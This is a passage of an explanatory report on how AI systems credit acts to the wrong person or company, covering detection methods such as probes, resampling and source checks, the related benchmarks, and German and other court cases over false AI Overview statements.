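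Steering DeepSeek-Coder towards the known correct answer fixed only 18% of its errors, so a better probe wouldn't always help. The researchers also tried restating the probe's answer in the prompt, which raised accuracy by 0.205 on average across six models and by 0.407 for DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder's gain is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the probe found the right pairing in only 14% of the model's wrong answers. The setups may have differed, since Qwen2.5-7B started at 76% accuracy in one experiment and 57% in the other. The researchers did not keep the records of individual trials that might have explained the discrepancy.

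The experiment differed greatly from a chatbot naming the wrong person. The prompts were artificial lists, every answer was a single token, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. The questions also gave the noun and asked for its task, whereas a question about who did something gives the act and asks for the actor. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest that models may look up the answers to these two kinds of question in different ways. Both the warning score and the repair require access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT.

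Ravulapalli and colleagues also found that the probe did little better than guessing on the model's wrong answers when a later instruction in the prompt replaced an earlier pairing. The method might therefore fail when a prompt contains both a false report and its correction, as Grok's prompts did when users gave it two names for the Bondi hero.

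## How can a wrong attribution be detected or prevented?

The most direct way to check an attribution is to find an independent source that attributes the act to the same person. Methods that use only the model itself, such as asking it again or reading its activations, can often detect guesses, but they do much worse when a strong association has produced the wrong name. If misattributions are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Asking for clarification and abstaining both reduce errors, but in tests so far they have also prevented many correct answers.

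### Deciding who the name refers to

Before checking facts about "Dick Hanley", a fact-checker has to decide which Dick Hanley they are about. Each entity in a database such as Wikidata has its own identifier. The checker can list everyone with the name, use details such as dates and occupations to pick one, and mark the name as unresolved if the details fit more than one person. The checker then compares each fact only with the chosen person's record, as D-FActScore does for biographies.

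This catches answers that merge the biographies of two people with the same name, but not answers that credit someone with a different name. For example, an answer that swapped Anthropic's and Axiom Math's proofs would pass, because the two companies are easy to tell apart. The step can also fail if the database itself has merged two people or doesn't include the person, and most private individuals aren't included.

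A language model can do the matching, but it may rely too heavily on names. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid the names in 500 pairs of records and checked whether models still matched them. Both records in each pair described the same entity, so the test can reveal a reliance on names but not how often a model wrongly matches two entities that share a name. Han and colleagues measured that error in their test on French suppliers.

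### Checking the source for the actor as well as the act

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web, checks whether a citation's link works, then whether the page is relevant, and then whether it supports the claim. To catch a wrong attribution, the last step needs to check separately whether the page confirms the achievement, quote or incident, and whether it credits the same person, organisation or AI system.

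1. Does the link open?
2. Is the page about the right event?
3. Does the page report the act?
4. Does the page name the same actor for that act?

The quote that ChatGPT credited to Volodymyr Zelensky would pass the first three checks but fail the fourth, because the cited article attributed it to Yulia Svyrydenko.

A source check shows only that the claim agrees with the source. The fake Bondi article names Edward Crabtree, so Grok's answer would pass all four questions. The checker also needs a second source that wasn't copied from the first, and there may not be one in the hours after an event.

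Software can catch some wrong attributions. *SEVA* (2026) describes a model trained to check claims against sources. The model rejected "Penicillin was discovered in 1928 by Marie Curie" when the source named Alexander Fleming. It also accepted a paraphrase about Einstein's Nobel Prize that the answer key rejected, though the paraphrase named the right man. The researchers suggest giving more weight to mismatched proper nouns. That should catch more misattributions, but it could also make the model reject correct claims about Ahmed al Ahmed, whose name newspapers spelled three ways.

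*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites two results from 2024 on how well models check attributions. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored about 80% at deciding whether a given source supported a claim. Models asked to find the paper a claim came from succeeded 4.2–18.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for people. Newer models should do better at both tasks, but finding the right source is probably still harder.

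A model that checks claims may also answer from memory instead of from the source. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested for this by changing the reference answers that models use for marking, in one item replacing John Hurt with Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man. A model that still marks "John Hurt" as correct is ignoring its reference. Ignoring the reference does no harm here because the reference is false, but it could when a reliable page reports something new or surprising.

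*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) compared checkers by planting more and more factual errors in answers and measuring how consistently each checker's scores fell. Models acting as judges generally tracked the errors less well than other techniques. One judge's scores had a correlation of −0.63 with the level of error, compared with −0.82 for a pipeline that split the answer into sentences and used a separate model to test whether the reference supported each one. The pipeline also used a larger language model, which may explain part of the difference.

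Numbers need to be checked as carefully as names. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studies misattributed numbers in papers that AI research agents write. An agent's files can hold thousands of results, and the same value often appears for different quantities, so finding a number in the files is weak evidence that the paper attributes it correctly. The main difficulty is establishing which result the claim refers to.

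### Asking again and comparing the answers

If no source is available, a checker can ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes two well-known versions. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, measures how much the responses vary. Semantic entropy, also from 2023, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that different wordings don't count as disagreement. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is:

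$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c)$$

Suppose we ask a model ten times who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". If it answers Kaplan six times, Tay three times and a third name once, the entropy of its answers is 0.90, which is a useful warning. If it wrongly answers Kaplan all ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters by drawing 15 extra answers per question from four open models. They separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied, and scored each detection method on both kinds by AUROC, the same ranking measure as in *Legible Failures* (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones.

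The second result follows almost directly from the definition, since identical answers have zero entropy. The other methods also got worse, which is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the score of a probe of the model's activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong.

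*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the closest evidence on wrong names. The researchers asked two small open models for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, and divided the wrong answers by how strongly they depended on the person named in the question. Comparing five resampled answers detected the weakly dependent errors with an AUROC of 0.84 and the strongly dependent ones with an AUROC of 0.62. Overshadowing would mostly produce strongly dependent errors, so resampling is probably a poor way to detect it.

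Reasoning may make errors harder to detect by comparing a model's repeated answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on one set of maths problems and from 61% to 74% on a set of multiple-choice science questions. But reasoning also made wrong answers less common. The share of problems on which the models were right less than half the time fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Althoubi didn't test questions about names, where the effect could be different.

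Asking a different model helps more than asking the same one again. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of those questions. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model and combined probes of both models. On the repeated errors of Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88. The second model's probe alone scored 0.87, so it accounted for most of the improvement. Two models are less likely to disagree about a famous misquotation, because both probably learned it from the same web pages.

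### Flagging names as the model writes them

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag doubtful names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They had models write long answers full of details, and Claude 4 Sonnet then looked up each entity on the web and labelled it as supported or not. From these labels, a probe learned to turn the activations $h_i$ at each token into a probability that the token belongs to an unsupported entity:

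$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also trained a small set of extra weights inside the model reached 0.90. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities, this version caught 72% of the unsupported ones. The probes add almost no computation to writing an answer, while semantic entropy required ten extra samples for each entity.

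The extra weights can change the model's answers. When they were trained without any constraint, a judge preferred the modified Llama 3.1 8B to the original only 36% of the time. Training the modified model to stay close to the original's output removed that disadvantage and barely affected detection.

These scores probably overstate how well the probes would catch misattributions. Obeso and colleagues note that many factual errors assert a false relationship between real entities, so there is no single invented entity to flag. If a model credits Kaplan with Tay's paper, both Kaplan and the paper exist. The labels sometimes covered a longer phrase in such cases, so the probes may have learned to recognise some of these errors, but the main scores don't show how many.

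*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested probes on the same two kinds of error. In Llama 3 8B, three types of probe had AUROCs of 0.91–0.93 for errors that depended weakly on the person in the question and 0.58–0.69 for errors that depended strongly on them. These strongly dependent errors made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects, or roughly three in ten of the wrong answers. When a model recalls a wrong association, its activations look much like those of correct recall. In the failures in *Legible Failures*, by contrast, the right pairing was in the prompt and a probe could sometimes recover it.

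Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, but they can run its text through an open model. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model usually lost only 0.02–0.04 in AUROC on another model's answers. Asking a model whether its own sentence contained a hallucination was less reliable, with AUROCs of 0.81–0.89 on trivia answers and 0.58–0.68 on long ones.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one pair of probes to find entities and predict which are hallucinated, and another pair to grade the model's corrections and retractions.

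### Swapping the actor to test the checker

Anyone who relies on an automatic checker can test whether it detects wrong attributions. They take true claims, change only the person, organisation or AI system credited, and run the checker on both versions. They then measure the share of altered claims it rejects and the share of originals it accepts. Without the originals, a checker that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

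*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to change the subject of a sentence and keep every other word, so that "Paris is the capital city of France" becomes "Athens is the capital city of France". A realistic test of attribution needs substitutes that are harder to detect, such as a namesake, a colleague or a rival laboratory.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) reports a test of this kind on answers about meetings. GPT-5.2 planted one error in each of 239 correct answers, sometimes by crediting a statement to a different participant. An automated scorer called MARC caught 219 of the errors (92%). Of the 20 it missed, 14 were changed numbers and three were reversed claims, so at most three were swapped speakers. The result is encouraging, but MARC had the full transcript, and a changed speaker may be easier to notice there than in a collection of web pages.

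Automatic name swaps can leave errors that could let a checker reject a claim without consulting the source. The program behind *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations that refer to the replaced name, and it sometimes produces implausible claims, such as a birth in a non-American city "in Illinois".

Swapping a fact in a source can also leave the old answer elsewhere in the text the model sees. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed a fact in the passages that a model had cited. If the model still gave the old answer, the paper attributed it to the model's weights. But the test changed only the body of each passage, so a passage about the 2016 Olympics could give the year as 2029 and still have "2016" in its title. Depending on the model and data, 31–95% of the cases first attributed to the weights had the old value in a title or in the question. The uncorrected figures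 were about twice as high as they should have been.

### Benchmarks that score wrong entities separately

For *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) had GPT-4 insert errors into true sentences from Wikipedia biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish. Two native speakers of each language checked the results, which left 3,116 pairs of sentences. An entity error replaces one name, place or date with another. For example, the founder of Indonesia's National Awakening Party becomes the founder of the Democratic Party of Japan. A relation error changes how the entities are connected, and a sentence error replaces the claim with an entirely different one.

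*Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to answers and dialogue summaries and added Hindi. The table gives the percentage of English errors that each model classified correctly.

| Model | 2025, entity | 2025, sentence | 2026 answers, entity | 2026 summaries, entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 51.6 | 96.1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.6 | 9.5 | 91.3 | 84.7 |
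| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 12.7 | 89.8 | 82.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 94.1 | 20.4 | 90.2 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.0 | 0.8 | 77.5 | 69.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not tested | Not tested | 94.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 93.6 | 86.2 |

These rates measure how often the models classified a known error correctly, not how often they would detect one. The models were given the true version beside the altered one and only had to choose the error's type from three options. A model that always answered "entity" would score 100% in the entity columns. GPT-4o tended to label sentence errors as entity errors, which partly explains its 99.3%. It had also helped to create the errors, which may have given it an advantage.

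The entity category also fits misattribution poorly. It includes wrong dates and places, while the 2026 dataset counts attribution errors as relation errors. GPT-4o correctly classified 86.7% of the relation errors in English answers and 79.0% in summaries. *InFi-Check* (2026) also has a separate category for swapped entities, but its example changes the title of a play, not the actor. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for marking dialogue summaries, fits better because it has one category for swapped speakers and another for linking the wrong items together.

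### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose 200 of an organisation's 10,000 records (2%) name the wrong party. Its detector flags 90% of the wrong records (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the correct ones alone (its specificity). It catches 180 errors and misses 20, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 correct records, or 490. Only 180 of the 670 flags, about 27%, are right.

In general, for sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $b$ of wrong records, the share of flags that are right is:

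$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

If 20% of the records were wrong instead of 2%, 82% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Developers often test detectors on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the flags look far more reliable than they would be in an archive with few errors.

The next table applies published detection rates to the same 10,000 records. The first published probe is Obeso and colleagues' version with the extra weights. The other two rows come from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* and use a middle warning threshold. None of these tests used real archives, so the results are only a rough guide.

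| Detector | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 95 | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27 |
| Probe for unsupported entities, long answers | 72.3 | 90 | 145 | 55 | 980 | 13 |
| Probe, weakly dependent errors | 86.7 | 92.5 | 173 | 27 | 735 | 19 |
| Probe, strongly dependent errors | 60.1 | 67.9 | 120 | 80 | 3,146 | 4 |

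A detector can save a lot of work even if only 27% of the records it flags contain a wrong attribution. If checking a record takes five minutes, reviewing the 670 flagged records takes about 56 hours, compared with 833 hours for the whole archive. Letting software change every flagged name automatically would be a mistake, because it would alter 490 correct records along with the 180 wrong ones.

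A second check on the flagged records helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same accuracy and fully independent errors, it would keep 162 of the true flags and about 25 of the false ones, so 87% of the remaining flags would be right, but the total missed would rise from 20 to 38. Asking the same model twice wouldn't improve the flags this much, because it often repeats its mistakes.

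### Asking, answering separately and abstaining

The simplest way to avoid merging namesakes is to ask which one the user means. How much this hurts performance depends on how often the system asks. In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's test, agents that could hold back or ask never acted on the wrong target, but their task success fell by more than half. It makes more sense to ask only when several candidates fit and the choice affects the answer. Even then, the system may miss the ambiguity, because a search may return only the famous candidate.

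If the model can't ask the user which namesake they mean, it can give a separate answer for each one. Including sample answers of this kind makes the prompt longer, and in the AmbigDocs test they reduced the merging of namesakes in GPT-4 but barely reduced it in the other models.

Asking separate questions can also help when a model has to choose between two similar people. In a test on pairs of scientists, Hu and colleagues also asked whether the deciding fact ruled out the wrong scientist and whether it fitted the right one. One Claude setup answered both questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors, so asking about each candidate first and then comparing the answers could prevent up to about that share, using two extra questions per item. The other errors would probably remain, because the model got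 at least one of the separate questions wrong.

A model can also decline to answer. Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever their probe's score for a token passed a threshold, and replaced the answer with a statement such as "I don't know". On a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy on the attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, and correct answers fell from about 21 to 10.

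| Outcome per 100 questions | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 21.2 | 9.6 |
| Wrong answer | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| No answer | 23.9 | 80.9 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong name does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the probe raises the total score from about −34 to about zero. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it lowers the score from 21 to 10.

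Training a model to refuse works less well for errors that come from strong associations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* describes training Llama 3 8B to decline questions that had led to errors only weakly dependent on such associations. The model then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to strongly dependent errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had been able to answer correctly, so it was no better than chance at telling strongly dependent errors from correct answers. Training it directly on the strongly dependent errors raised its refusal rate for those questions only to 33%.

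### Keeping a source with each claim

A source beside each claim lets a reader check who did it without starting a new search. One link at the end of a paragraph is less useful, because the page may confirm what happened but not who was responsible. But separate citations take more work to verify. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can split into dozens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls.

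A linked source may not support the claim it is cited for. A 2023 audit of commercial search chatbots, cited in *Beyond fabrication*, found that citations fully supported only about half of the chatbots' sentences. Work from 2026, cited in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, found that agents doing long research tasks usually gave working, relevant links, but their claims matched the linked pages much less often, especially after many searches.

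A system can check and repair its citations before showing the answer. The guard in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) flags a doubtful citation, ranks the other passages by the words they share with the claim, and proposes the best match as a replacement. Before moving the citation, it checks that the new passage supports the claim. This check is needed because a passage that contradicts a claim can share most of its words, as a fact check of the Crabtree story would. If no passage supports the claim, the name itself may be wrong, which moving the citation won't fix.

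Even a citation that supports the claim may not show where the model got the name. *Cited but Unused* found that for 1.2–15.7% of the claims that a source could support, the model answered from its weights and attached a passage that supported the claim. This does no harm when the name is right, but it can mislead someone tracing an error, because the model didn't use the cited page.

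## What happens when someone is blamed for another's conduct?

In 2026, two German courts ordered Google to stop showing AI answers that blamed a company or a person for what others had done. Both orders are provisional, and they prohibit the false statements but award no compensation. People who lose credit for an achievement have fewer legal options, because the law mostly protects reputation, which a missing credit rarely damages.

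### How two publishers became part of a scam

On 20 January 2026, somebody searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word to people who typed the shop's name. The results included an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from web pages. According to the judgment of LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, the summary began with "Yes" and described the shop and GeraMond, a subsidiary of the publishing house, as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps, demands for money customers had already paid, and frequent name changes. An overview six days later added that the shop billed people for services such as company directory entries on the basis of phone calls that never took place.

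The claim about phone calls came from a law firm's article warning readers about a different company. Both overviews cited this article as their first source, but it didn't mention the publishers. None of the other linked pages connected the publishers with the firms the overviews named.

This is mainly conflation, because the overviews treated several companies as one business. They also included a fabricated link between the companies, which no source described. The court didn't decide whether the other firms had cheated anyone, so the overviews applied an unproven accusation to the wrong company.

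The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and emailed the same letter. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

The court issued its judgment on 28 May (case 26 O 869/26). It barred Google from repeating eight of the ten claims that the publishing house had challenged and seven of the nine that the subsidiary had challenged. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

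The same two claims failed for both companies. One was that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court didn't think this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown it was false. The other was that they sold subscriptions dishonestly. Readers might have inferred this, but it wasn't in either overview.

### Why the court treated the summary as Google's own statement

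German law distinguishes between people who cause a violation directly and those who only contribute to it. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts have long treated search engines as contributors, so they are liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as having caused the violation directly.

- The overview answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and gave readers advice. It did more than list pages.
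- It made claims that none of the linked pages made. The court gave this point the most weight.
- Google introduced the feature, and nobody else controls its algorithms.
- The publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue. The law firm had written nothing about them, and if Google only had to act on obvious violations, it could ignore any false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

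Google relied on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018, that court held that search engines needn't check pages in advance, because the internet would be unusable without them and they have no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich judges replied that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, and that Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The other ruling, from 2013, limited Google's duties over autocomplete suggestions. The judges said it didn't apply because an overview gives an answer, whereas autocomplete suggests a question.

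Google also argued that the claims might be true, and submitted bad reviews of the publishers. The court found that the reviews were about service and orders, not about customers being tricked into subscriptions, and that a review by an unknown user doesn't prove that what it says is true. A sworn statement denied any connection with the other firms, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it.

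Free speech didn't protect the summaries either. The court classed the claim about dubious practices as an opinion, and German law protects even unfounded opinions to a large extent. But this opinion rested on a false connection, and the judges also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it wasn't anyone's conviction.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, since these publishers had complained twice. The ruling therefore doesn't make Google liable for everything its AI writes.

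*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal. No appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In German interim proceedings, an appeal can go no further than the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice will probably first address the issue in another case. Vetrugno points to a competition case from Hamm in which an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice is allowed.

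### The Aachen doctor

In October 2026, German lawyers reported a second ruling against Google, by the regional court in Aachen. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the claimant was a doctor who had been a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until the end of June. On 28 August, a colleague told him about the results of searching for his name with "Freistellung" (suspension from work). Google's AI Mode, the part of the search engine where AI writes a full answer, stated that he had been suspended, had a criminal conviction and had been involved in several labour court cases. These details all concerned another former university professor.

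The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed, and searches with other terms produced similar texts. The doctor then applied for an injunction. Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, reported on 8 October that the court had granted it less than six weeks after the doctor's first complaint.

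The Aachen case is a simpler example of misattribution than the Munich one. The AI attributed a real person's conviction and court cases to someone else in the same profession. The doctor really had just left his hospital, which probably made the suspension more believable.

He could also have a ground for complaint that the publishers lacked. EU data protection law protects only individuals, so the Munich court couldn't apply it to the two companies.

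The Aachen decision may not go as far as the Munich one in treating an AI answer as the platform's own statement. Pfitzer writes that the Aachen court held Google responsible as a "Störer", a term that covers direct and indirect contributors. Google knew about the mix-up and had refused to act, so a court could have reached the same result under the older search engine rules if it considered the violation obvious. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, counts two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech, presumably those in Munich and Aachen.

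### Namesakes, wrong roles and misplaced lawsuits

Similar errors have affected people and companies outside these two rulings.

| Party named | What the AI answer claimed | What was real | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffery Battle, US aerospace educator | He had pleaded guilty to plotting war against the United States | The conviction of Jeffrey Leon Battle | Conflation |
| Ashley MacIsaac, Canadian fiddler | He had convictions for sexual offences | Apparently, the record of a man with the same surname | Conflation |
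| Martin Bernklau, German court reporter | He had committed crimes that he had reported on | The crimes, committed by defendants in his articles | Right person, wrong role |
| Wolf River Electric, Minnesota solar company | The state's attorney general was suing it | Lawsuits against other solar companies | Probably conflation |
| Airbus | It had made the Air India plane that crashed in June 2025 | The crash of a Boeing 787 | Wrong company |

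Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 because its search engine, Bing, had combined his biography with the other man's. As in the merged John Hemming biography, each fact in the summary was true of a real person. A federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024, so the court never decided whether merging two accurate biographies is defamation.

In December 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled MacIsaac's concert after seeing a Google AI Overview, before he could correct the error. The First Nation later apologised. An injunction would have come too late to save the concert.

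The reporter Martin Bernklau had covered trials for many years, so web pages often put his name next to descriptions of crimes. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot treated him as the offender. No one with a similar name was involved, so checking which Martin Bernklau the pages referred to wouldn't have helped.

PPC Land reports that the solar company Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 over "fabricated statements about a non-existent attorney general lawsuit". Minnesota's attorney general had not sued Wolf River but had sued other solar companies, so the AI may have attached one of those cases to the wrong name rather than invented a lawsuit. The distinction makes little difference to whether the claim about Wolf River is defamatory, because it is false either way.

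Google's AI Overviews gave different answers to similar searches about the crash, and some named Airbus instead of Boeing. A substitution like this spares one company as well as blaming another. News reports often mention Airbus as Boeing's main rival, which may be why its name appeared in the answers.

### Whether readers should have checked

At the Munich hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold a publisher responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

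The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that after losing, Google repeated its argument that "people can dig deeper and verify". It also notes that users almost never click the sources in AI Overviews.

In the Munich case, a reader who clicked through to the first source could have found the error, because that source didn't mention the publishers. Checking is less reliable when two people have the same or similar names, so the duty to check offers the least protection in some of the most damaging cases. Someone who looked up Battle's supposed conviction would have found reports of a real conviction, of a person with nearly the same name, and might have become more confident in the false claim.

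The Munich judges noted that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so they didn't have to decide whether a prominent warning would have changed the outcome. PPC Land may therefore go too far in reading the judgment as rejecting the "AI" label as a defence.

A US court has given warnings more weight. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings about errors and on the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the claim. That case involved a fabricated accusation rather than a real one attached to the wrong person. Unlike the journalist, the organisers who cancelled MacIsaac's concert believed what they read. A general warning also appears beside correct answers, so it doesn't help a reader identify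 a wrong name.

### Whether search engine immunity covers AI answers

The EU's Digital Services Act limits the liability of companies that store or pass on other people's content. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from most claims over information that somebody else provided. Under both laws, a company's liability for an AI summary may depend on who is considered to have provided it.

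Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues for liability because an AI overview rewrites other people's words and involves editorial discretion, much as a newspaper article does. The essay also cites Air Canada, which tried to avoid honouring a discount its chatbot had promised by calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

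Misattribution is a particularly strong argument against immunity. The act and the name may both appear in the sources, but if no source connects them, the company's system created the only false part of the statement. Immunity is easier to defend when a model repeats an error from a source. The fake Bondi article named Edward Crabtree, so Grok had a source for the wrong name, although it added details of its own.

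US courts could reach a different result from the Munich judges. Search Engine Journal's *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* notes that the American instinct to treat platforms as immune intermediaries developed when search engines mostly showed links.

Google has also won cases in Germany. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed a case brought by plastic surgeons because it didn't consider the text false when read as a whole. A Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI results about imitation perfumes, according to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*. Neither decision contradicts the Munich one, because the Frankfurt court found no false statement and the Berlin claims weren't about reputation.

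### Fault, and what a complaint changes

Nobody at Google decided to accuse the publishers of anything. This doesn't matter for an injunction, because German law lets a court stop a violation without finding anyone at fault. Damages are harder to get because they generally require at least negligence.

US defamation law also requires proof that the publisher was at fault. A private person usually has to show negligence, while a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, which is difficult when software generated the statement and no employee had read it.

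A complaint makes fault easier to prove. The Aachen doctor told Google about the mix-up the day he learned of it, and after Google refused to act, it could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. Complaints would therefore matter even if higher courts rejected the Munich reasoning. But they protect people unevenly, because nobody can complain about an answer they don't know about, and the doctor found out only because a colleague had searched for him.

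### Whether companies can correct these errors

By the time of the judgment, Google was distinguishing between the Munich companies. Searches for the publisher and "Betrugsmasche" produced a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google argued that this removed the need for an injunction. The court disagreed, because the algorithms could produce the old claims again and Google hadn't signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if they did.

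The judges suggested comparing each overview with the pages behind it. That would have worked in this case, since no page connected the publishers to the other firms. But The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI startup Oumi in which AI Overviews answered 91% of questions correctly, and the linked pages didn't support 56% of those correct answers. If Google withheld every unsupported answer, it would avoid errors like the Munich one but lose more than half of its correct answers.

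Google could limit the check to damaging claims about named people and companies. Even then, the system would have to work out whom each page describes, or a page about the wrong Battle would seem to support the claim.

Companies may name fewer people to avoid liability. Slobodan Manić, who wrote the Search Engine Journal article, expects liability to make AI search tools hedge about businesses they can't clearly identify, or leave them out. He says he doesn't know whether this will happen, and no platform has announced it. If he is right, some misattributions would become omissions, probably most often for people with common names or little coverage.

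### When the loss is credit, not reputation

None of these claimants had lost credit for something they did. Suppose an AI Overview mixes up the two computer-checked proofs and credits Axiom Math with proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic would struggle to call this defamation, because the statement doesn't mention Anthropic or include anything bad about it. Even the statement about the debt collection agency, which did name the Munich publishers, wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof.

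Other areas of law offer partial remedies.

- Copyright law in many countries gives authors a right to recognition as the author of their work. This could help a writer or photographer whose work appears under someone else's name. It doesn't cover a rescue, a scientific discovery or the idea behind a proof, and US federal law gives most writers no such right.
- Unfair competition law can stop a business from taking credit for a rival's product. The Berlin claim failed because the trademark owner and Google weren't competitors, and most people who lose credit would face the same obstacle. An AI developer might not, since it does compete with Google.
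- EU data protection law lets people correct inaccurate information about themselves. "Edward Crabtree disarmed the gunman" contains no information about Ahmed al Ahmed, so it isn't clear that he would have anything to correct. He would have a better case against an answer that named him as a bystander who only watched.

Someone wrongly given credit sometimes has a stronger claim than the person who deserved it. German courts have long allowed people to object to quotes falsely attributed to them, even though the real speaker may have no way to get the credit corrected.

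Someone who loses credit mostly depends on the AI company's willingness to fix the answer. Manić advises businesses to check AI tools' answers about them regularly, and to describe themselves consistently on every page the tools might read. This could help a company with a confusing name, but it would have done little for Ahmed, whose name major news outlets had published before Grok credited someone else.

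## Can incident records and audits name the right system?

Public records of AI incidents usually name a company and often a product, but rarely an exact version. People or language models take those names mostly from news reports, so a mistake in the news can end up in the record. Two 2026 studies measured errors in labels that models assign, but neither gives an error rate for the company names. The EU's reporting rules call for more detail, but nobody has to publish the reports.

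### How people and models write the entries

The AI Incident Database collects public reports, mostly news articles, of harm or near harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain that a report is evidence, while an incident entry is the editors' short account of one event, which may draw on many reports. Each entry has four fields for the parties and systems involved:

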